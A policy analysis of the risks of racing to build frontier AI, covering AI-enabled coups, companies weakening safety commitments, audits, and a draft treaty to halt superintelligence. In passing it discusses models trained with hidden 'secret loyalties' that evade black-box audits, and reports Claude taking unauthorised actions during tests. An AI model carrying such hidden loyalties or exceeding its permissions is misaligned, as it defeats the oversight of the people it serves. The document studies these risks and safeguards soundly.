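Even a three-year lead at home would not put X in charge of the country, because X would have no soldiers and a president with human soldiers could send them to its offices. Davidson told AXRP it was unclear whether exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup. He thought its most obvious use would be to help get loyal AI into the army and the government. X could therefore turn its lead into control of the country mainly through institutions that had already handed their work to AI. Davidson makes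 an exception for superintelligence that could quickly design and produce weapons outside the official military, but he acknowledges that this relies on more speculative claims about its abilities.

*AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing Forethought's study, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize power in the country that leads in AI. Davidson expects that an America without a dictator would share some of its gains with foreigners, because its companies would compete to sell them AI and many of its politicians value trade and allies. A dictator could order every company to charge foreigners as much as possible. So a Brazilian who hopes America wins has as much reason as an American to care who controls the winner.

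### Whether competitors and open models would be enough

Competition at the frontier has lasted so far. According to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of scientific knowledge as of April 2025. The same three companies had the strongest public models in late 2026, so the frontier had not narrowed to one or two developers. Forethought acknowledges that many more organisations had trained models near the frontier since 2020 than in the two decades before.

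Davidson thinks even two independent developers would bring much of the benefit. An army could, for example, let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to shut it down. This guards against secret loyalty and exclusive access, since a plotter in one company would not control the other company's AI. It guards much less against a president who openly demands obedience and can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

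Models with openly available weights let citizens, journalists and opposition parties use capable AI without a company's permission. In late 2026, the best of these models were only some months behind the frontier, less than the one or two years that Forethought said less wealthy groups often needed to catch up. But if AI advanced at nine times the ordinary pace, a model six months behind would lack four and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. Its users would also have far fewer chips to run it on than a leading company or government.

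The best open-weight models are Chinese. An American who worries about the power of American AI companies can download one of these models instead, which provides a modest check on those companies. A race that left China far behind would weaken this check, unless American developers released comparable open-weight models.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train military and government AI to obey the law rather than any individual. This would make some coups harder than they are now, because a soldier can be frightened or bribed and an AI system might not be. Davidson thinks societies could eventually become much more resistant to coups than today's democracies if the AI doing their work reliably refused to help anyone undermine elections or courts. In that case, AI would make the preferred side's victory more valuable.

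But the law does not always give a clear answer. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim to be acting lawfully, and the AI would have to decide whose orders count. It could also have less information than a human officer and be easier to deceive. One option Forethought considers is training AI to predict how a committee would interpret the rules, much as people defer to a supreme court. But if the AI deferred to the committee completely, the committee could seize power itself.

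Strict obedience to the law could also prevent changes that later generations welcome. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because colonies illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a difficult problem. Human soldiers can decide what to do when a crisis comes, but the developers of military AI have to build in an answer beforehand, even if they never discuss the question. If a race makes governments deploy these systems before discussing it, the people writing the contracts will probably choose the answer.

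### How likely Davidson thinks a coup is

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, with no time limit, and called the number "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would develop superintelligence with few effective checks on their chief executives. He was less sure that anyone would try something as flagrant as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested a chance of about 40% for each of two uncertain steps, which gives 16% when multiplied, and added that the total should perhaps be higher because the attempt could come from a company or from the president.

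On The Cognitive Revolution, he put the chance of a coup in the next 30 years at 10%, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI. He attributed the risk to fast AI progress, unregulated AI companies and a poorly constrained president. He gave no number for the next five years, but could not rule out a coup in that time, because AI might automate AI research within three. He does not appear to have revised these estimates by late 2026. His reasons remain, since progress has accelerated and Congress has still passed no law to regulate frontier AI.

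On these figures, AI adds about eight percentage points to the risk. Racing causes only part of that increase, and nobody has estimated how much. Even the full eight points would be well below the 20% limit in the earlier worked example. But for a favourite that improves its odds only from 80% to 85%, the limit is about 6%, so an increase of eight points would be too much and four would be acceptable.

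A coup could also be worse than a victory by the rival. Davidson thinks rule by one person would be worse than rule by ten, who would have to compromise with each other, and AI could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. If a coup were as bad as a catastrophe, the limits would fall to 12% and about 3.5%. Half of the eight points would then be enough to make racing a mistake for the favourite.

Supporters of racing can answer that Davidson considers China and Russia more vulnerable than the United States, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power. If AI would make one-party rule in China permanent, an American victory is more valuable by comparison, and so is any improvement in America's odds of winning.

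Davidson's 10% figure covers only coups. Hadshar told Qureshi that power could also become concentrated even if elections continued. In her example, American parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Most people no longer have jobs, so they vote for whoever offers the best benefits, and many are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads. Most of this would follow from AI replacing human work, even without a race.

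Racing would matter more for whether anyone could undo a small group's takeover of the winning side. Hadshar points out that other countries helped end the worst dictatorships of the last century. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long contest with states that were visibly doing better. If one side won the AI race so completely that it had no rivals left, and a small group then took control of it, no other country could defeat or outperform it.

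## How racing changes an AI company

A company can change its character faster than a country can, because its directors can usually rewrite its rules without asking voters or a court. Such rules are much of the case for preferring one AI company to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published promises about safety or military use when they faced less competition, and have since changed them.

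| Company | Earlier promise | Position in 2026 | Date of change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A cap on what investors can earn | Ordinary shares with no cap | October 2025 | Large investors want ordinary shares |
| OpenAI | To stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Missing from new principles, but still in the Charter | April 2026 | Nobody should control AGI, so OpenAI should share it widely |
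| Anthropic | To pause training if safeguards fall behind | A promise to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are equally careful | February 2026 | A lone pause could leave careless developers in front |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Human oversight and respect for international law | February 2025 | Global competition, which democracies should lead |

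### How competition reaches a company's rules

Training frontier AI costs more than donors will give and, at first, more than customers will pay. A company that wants to keep up tends to change in steps:

1. It raises money from investors, who expect a return and often a say in its decisions.
2. It releases models sooner, to earn that return and keep its customers.
3. It drops safety rules that would hold it back while competitors carried on, or makes them depend on what competitors do.
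4. It takes military work, which brings income and allies in government.
5. It publishes less, because competitors read what it publishes.
6. Staff who object leave, and their replacements join the company as it is now.

OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. By the time Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with commitments that large cannot easily stop selling its best models for a year.

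Testing has sometimes become shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, whereas some had spent six months testing GPT-4. Companies also disclose less. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. When it withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

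Departures over safety can intensify the race as well as weaken resistance inside a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, then started a competitor. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. By late 2026 Anthropic was losing people for similar reasons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

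Companies in any growing industry can take most of these steps. A drug company with no close competitor still needs investors and keeps secrets. Racing matters to the extent that it makes a company take these steps sooner or go further than it otherwise would.

### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a financial return. In 2019, OpenAI added a company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It later said it set the cap so that it would not chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

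The nonprofit's control proved weak when its board tried to use it. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale, which gave them a financial motive in addition to loyalty and competition. But the threat was believable because Microsoft, which was also a competitor, was ready to hire them all.

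In December 2024 OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity". SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion the next spring, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed on October 28 gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its board. It also gave Microsoft about 27% and removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general required directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety and security.

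Competition was part of the reason OpenAI sought so much money from early on. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Elon Musk wrote that the company had no chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change in resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. A developer without competitors would also have needed billions eventually, but it could have waited for its income to grow. The race therefore mainly explains why OpenAI needed the money so soon.

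The loss of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence against the company than it looks, because the shorter mission that remained, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost exactly the one in its 2018 Charter. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the change to the restructuring, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces it to the version for 2024.

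The more important promise in OpenAI's Charter is to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles had abandoned this commitment, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor meets the test, and it has not announced that any does.

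When OpenAI promised in 2018 to help another project reach AGI first, it gave up nothing, because nobody was close. Keeping that promise now would mean giving up a great deal, and the company with the best claim to OpenAI's help would probably be Anthropic. This suggests that competition was one reason OpenAI dropped the clause. A change of belief could also explain the decision, since Altman now wants many people to share AGI, which fits badly with a promise to help one project get there first. If belief were the whole explanation, OpenAI could have replaced the clause with another way of avoiding a final sprint, such as a promise to slow down jointly with any project that was level with it.

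### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models by how dangerous they might be and set safeguards for each level. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

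The promise always had exceptions, and they grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors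 at that level can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic promises to match them. It does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND study that found security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition". According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

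Only competition explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. A developer with no competitors would also face unclear tests and impossible safeguards, but under the old policy it would have waited. Anthropic argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. This may well be true, but any company near the front can make the same argument, including a careless one.

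Later versions of the policy strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added no binding commitment to pause but repeated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic also stopped giving the complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now guarantees them to at least 200 employees. It attributes this change to sensitive information and the company's growth. Either could plausibly explain the change without a race, but fewer people can now check the full evidence.

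According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. This protects the company from impatient shareholders but makes its character depend heavily on a few people.

### Google and weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That autumn it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

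Google removed the list of banned uses on February 4, 2025. In a post that day, James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google thus used the argument for racing to justify dropping a promise that had helped to distinguish it.

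Other causes probably mattered more than the stated one. Google had already won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion in December 2022, before the race with OpenAI had really begun, which suggests it simply wanted a large customer. The change came two weeks after President Trump took office. The next day Google told staff it was ending its targets for hiring from under-represented groups. Those targets have nothing to do with China or AGI, so political pressure seems a good explanation for at least the timing. Competitors had also loosened their rules on military use first. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

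### Separating the race from money, politics and growth

Each cause should leave different traces:

| If the main cause is | Then one would expect |
|---|---|
| Racing | Rules loosen when a competitor draws level, and tighten again when the lead grows or everyone accepts the same limit |
| Money | Rules loosen before funding rounds and large contracts, even where competition is weak |
| Politics | Rules change after elections, along with policies unrelated to AI |
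| Changed beliefs about risk | The company publishes new evidence, and would keep the looser rule even if competitors accepted the stricter one |
| Growth | Large companies in calmer industries change in the same way |

Internal documents would be the best evidence. Musk's email is useful because he did not write it for the public, but no comparable document is available for Google's decisions in 2025 or Anthropic's in 2026.

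Another way to estimate the race effect at Anthropic is to compare what it says it will do alone with what it would like every company to do. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help to build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days by itself. If Amodei means both numbers, competition removes about three-quarters or more of the delay he considers right. This is probably an upper estimate, because a chief executive risks little by asking for a strict law if he expects Congress not to pass it.

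The February policy has a similar gap on the danger of a few people controlling the best AI. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can greatly accelerate research, every frontier developer show that no insider could use that AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting even the chief executive. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work on its own and use AI to search the logs for misconduct, but it doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

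Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic, in its share filing, treats AI that builds its own successors as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A month later, Amodei asked for a law to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. A company could hold both positions if it would accept a limit on everyone but not on itself alone. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's own conduct is a better guide than its request for the law to whether it can be trusted with victory.

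### When companies accepted a cost

Companies have also kept commitments that cost them money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two days after it gave up its promise to pause, and it held Mythos back from the public. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, which an executive said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, though it was not slowing development broadly.

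Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, days after Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work since April.

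The most direct test of the February policy, which dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, came on November 30. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei considers six weeks a lot to give up, since the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another.

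The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company is legally required to balance profit against the public benefit. One morning's price is weak evidence that investors accept this balance, and the delay may have reassured those who feared a leak or an accident. A year's delay would be a much harder test of their support.

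The company can reverse any of these decisions, which is their weakness. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." A competitor that cannot rely on Anthropic's delay has no reason to slow down in return, and supporters cannot count on Anthropic to delay again.

### Whether a company has to lead to have influence

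The companies' best reply is that a careful company that falls behind will become irrelevant. OpenAI made this argument in its 2018 Charter, which said the company must be "on the cutting edge" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei makes it for Anthropic. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that his Race to the Top works far better for a company at the frontier. A leading company attracts the staff others want, and legislators ask its opinion.

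There is evidence that companies copy good practice. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and that such policies informed laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. But Anthropic's first policy was influential even though the company was not ahead when it published the policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others this way to some extent without being in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that a company at the front pulls others into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and that the first does not make up for the second if even the leading company's safety standard is still far too low.

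Bad practices also spread between companies. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that competitor. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite went further in the same direction, but the company was following the others on conditional promises at least as much as leading them.

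Influence also helps only if the company uses it well. Calvin complained, among other things, about a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and in November he argued that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed. The criticism seems to have worked, which is encouraging, but it came from outside the company.

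### Whether the leading companies have grown alike

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on safety. Its scores work like an American grade average, where 4 is an A.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 |
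| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 |

The top three companies moved closer together, mainly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI grew slightly. No company scored above a D in either edition on its plans for controlling superhuman AI. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% in July 2025, and rated no company better than weak. Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may miss differences in how companies behave.

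The evidence from 2026 is less systematic. The International AI Safety Report, published that February, counted twelve companies that had issued or updated safety frameworks during 2025, so having one no longer distinguishes a careful company. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some releases during the summer. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, credits it with better-behaved models than OpenAI's and with probably improving its competitors' practices.

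If the better company raises the standards of the others, the future improves whoever wins, but the value premium shrinks. The more Amodei's Race to the Top succeeds, the less it should matter to anyone outside Anthropic whether the company stays in front. Suppose a win by the preferred company is worth 100, as in the earlier example, but a win by its rival is worth 80 instead of 40. Racing that raises the preferred company's chances from 60% to 75% then gains 3 points instead of 9. That gain disappears if racing makes the preferred company's win worth 4 points less. It also disappears if racing adds a catastrophe risk of about 3.2%, whereas in the earlier example it took 10.6%.

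Anthropic can answer that the others would become less careful again without a careful leader to match. That would justify staying close enough to the front that staff and customers can still choose it over its competitors, but not necessarily going faster than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The case for beating xAI or Meta is stronger, since their gap with Anthropic on these scores is much larger and has hardly narrowed.

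## Safeguards during a race and the costs of restraint

A side that worries about what racing does to it can keep competing and add safeguards, or it can slow down. Both options have drawbacks, and slowing down could itself require a good deal of surveillance.

Safeguards can be worthwhile even if they reduce the preferred side's chance of winning. In the earlier worked example, racing gave side A a 75% chance of victory but was no longer worthwhile once it lowered the value of that victory from 100 to 88. If safeguards halve the damage, a victory is worth 94, and competing with safeguards is better than both restraint and unprotected racing as long as A's chance of winning stays above about 67%.

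### Several developers instead of one

If several companies can build frontier AI, no single executive or official controls all of it. Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from more than one supplier, but adds that this is not enough. If every supplier used the same company's AI to design and pilot its machines, that company could corrupt them all, so the AI must also come from different developers.

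Having several developers of similar capability slows a country's progress somewhat, because they duplicate each other's work and divide the country's chips. It also gives spies more targets. The United States already has several frontier developers, but because of competition rather than policy, and no law guarantees that they will stay close in capability.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI that refused unlawful orders from anyone would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials provide now. Forethought also proposes that nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Each officer could direct only a small group of autonomous weapons, or large groups could act only after several people approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's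 citizens. It also wants them to have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI does not cooperate.

These rules take time to write and test, and they could also slow an army in battle. An army that must get three approvals before acting may lose to an enemy that doesn't need any. The appeals court majority in Anthropic's case had a similar worry about heavily constrained models. The rules require little loss of secrecy, since a government can publish much of what its AI will refuse to do without revealing how the AI works.

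Companies have partly adopted the idea. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, not every specialised one, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered for Pentagon contracts does not by itself require AI to refuse unlawful uses.

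Obedience to the law is also only as good a safeguard as the law and the people who apply it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if AI agents enforce the law, whoever controls them could gain unprecedented legal power, and that perfect enforcement could obstruct legal reform.

### Frontier AI for courts and legislatures

An executive branch with frontier AI could produce orders and legal arguments faster than a court or committee without it could examine them. Hadshar told Qureshi that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should therefore have frontier AI too. If the public cannot have access to a model that is very good at strategy, Forethought proposes giving trusted people outside the executive branch, including legislators from several parties, the same access as the head of state.

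Forethought would share more dangerous skills less widely. It would limit access to military research skills and have several government bodies oversee their use. It would give hacking skills first to the people who protect critical systems. Overseers who could not use a model themselves could at least read the records of how others had used it.

The main drawback of giving more offices access to the model is the risk to secrecy, since each one could leak what the model can do. The weights are at less risk, because people can use a model through a controlled connection without having a copy.

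In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, but legislators and judges would have received a commercial product, with no promise that it would match what the executive branch had. The early-access scheme of June 2026 serves the executive branch, and Congress and the courts do not appear to have an equivalent.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Outside audits could catch an executive or spy who had trained a model to serve them secretly. Auditors who can only question a model tend to miss such loyalties, but in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that checking the training data could reveal the ones they had planted. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and the history of changes to it.

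Giving outsiders full access gives up more secrecy than any other safeguard, because they would see nearly everything a rival would need to copy the model. If companies refuse, Forethought suggests giving full access to an internal team and less to outsiders, but the internal team might have to accuse the executives it works for.

Hadshar considers these audits useful but narrow, and thinks they could backfire by moving the danger from one group to another. For example, an audit showing that no company had corrupted the army's AI would also make it safer for a president to rely on that AI in a coup.

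The White House accord is the closest thing to adoption. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are due in January, after the six companies have hired their outside auditors. The auditors could look for hidden loyalties, but only if their instructions and access allow it. The commitments are still voluntary, though Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making them binding.

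### Emergency powers with an end date

An end date guards against Higgs's ratchet, in which governments keep powers they gained in a crisis. It barely slows the government, which can still act at once, but it reduces secrecy somewhat if officials have to explain in public why they need an extension.

But renewal can become routine. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Requiring the legislature's approval is stricter, but legislatures can also remove the time limit. Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

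The executive's new powers over AI do not appear to have such limits. The dispute over Fable 5 ended after 18 days, but the administration does not seem to have faced a deadline to lift its ban or seek approval to extend it.

A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, partly because many would-be plotters act only when they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that a government cannot rewrite an AI supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens that argument, because officials who could not change the terms could still punish the company and buy from a competitor.

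### What a treaty to slow down would require

Rivals that agreed to slow down would each want proof that the other was doing so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would provide it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. Its main terms are:

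- **Training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Governments ban work that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors may interview researchers, track their employment and station auditors in some organisations.
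- **Inspections.** A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.
- **Withdrawal.** A country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

Enforcement normally begins with sanctions, restrictions on assets and visa bans. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may sabotage a forbidden project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The target may be a country that never joined the treaty or has left it. The attacker must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

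The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, though each would still watch the other through its intelligence agencies. This veto would protect the United States from unwanted inspections, but it would make the treaty weakest against the two countries that matter most. Together, the two could also amend the treaty for everyone else.

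Scher and colleagues accept that there was no political will for such a treaty in 2025, and Trump has since rejected much milder cooperation with China. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that a campaign called Team Human has begun to demand an international agreement to slow AI.

### The cost of enforcement at home

Inspection does not have to damage a democracy. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors spent years monitoring traffic at the gates of a rocket plant in Utah, with no obvious harm to American liberties. But they stayed outside the buildings, whereas the AI treaty would put inspectors inside private data centres and let them question scientists.

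The chip limit alone would affect few people, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. Research is harder to police. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Governments would therefore have to watch researchers as well as chips. Scher thinks that probably thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier.

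Scher lists 28 possible measures, including search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers and official review of papers before publication. Scher cites as one precedent the rule that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", so restraint could bring a similar secrecy law to AI. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse some measures for political repression or excessive surveillance. For example, a government could use a search for hidden chips as a pretext to read an opponent's files. Other measures are much safer, such as protecting whistleblowers, which requires little surveillance, or using software that scans a company's code and reports only violations.

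Without the research ban, surveillance might have to spread much further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and eventually they would have to monitor home computers.

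The longer a race lasts before the two sides agree to stop, the more intrusive the agreement may have to be. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of that research, so inspectors would now also have to check what people use existing models for. The methods Scher and colleagues list include automatic screening of prompts and answers. A government that controlled the screening could use it to search for dissent as easily as for forbidden research.

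Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible when they wrote in 2024 than it is now, because the leading companies now use their models both to serve customers and to build the next models.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they think the current course is far more dangerous because it could let one to ten people control superintelligence. They would keep the powers narrow, make their use transparent and have several countries control them. Their comparison is convincing for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who expects slow progress would have to accept decades of monitoring to avert a distant danger.

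The draft treaty sensibly has no end date, since each side would prepare to race as the date approached. But the national laws that carry it out could expire every few years unless legislatures renewed them. The draft already has a similar rule for emergencies, when its chief administrator may change some limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

Any harm from enforcing restraint makes racing look better by comparison. If enforcement lowered the value of A's victory from 100 to 95 in the worked example, the value of restraint would fall from 76 to 73. Racing could then lower the value of A's victory by 16 points, rather than 12, before becoming the worse choice.

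### Whether one international project would be safer

Under some proposals, countries would build advanced AI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, able to disarm other armies and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Sharing control among several governments would therefore be safer, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

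Forethought prefers a temporary coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. One reason is that the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. Another is that authoritarian rule has less support in the countries most likely to join a coalition. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely coalition countries.

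Sharing control among governments helps only while they remain independent of one another. A single international project, like a merged American one, would have no competitors to expose its abuses. Hadshar worries about putting all AI development in one institution and prefers a model based on Intelsat, which many countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under this model, an international body would govern AI development but hire several competing companies to do the work.

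The draft treaty avoids this danger at first, because it creates a body of inspectors rather than a joint AI project. But it suggests a cautious, globally monitored project as one condition for lifting the ban, and that project would need the same protections.

### If the preferred side falls behind

A side that slows down alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

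Amadori and colleagues explain that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage think the leader could then stop every other country's AI programme by threat or force. They quote Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once America is certain to win. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, an offer that would look much less generous to an American if it came from Beijing.

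A government that feared such a deal might take desperate measures first. Katzke and Futerman think it could attack the leader's data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. It could also seize its country's AI companies. Forethought expects a government to take over any private project that is about to build AGI, and to do so hastily and without allies. A government that had held back and then found its rival far ahead would have even less time to design safeguards.

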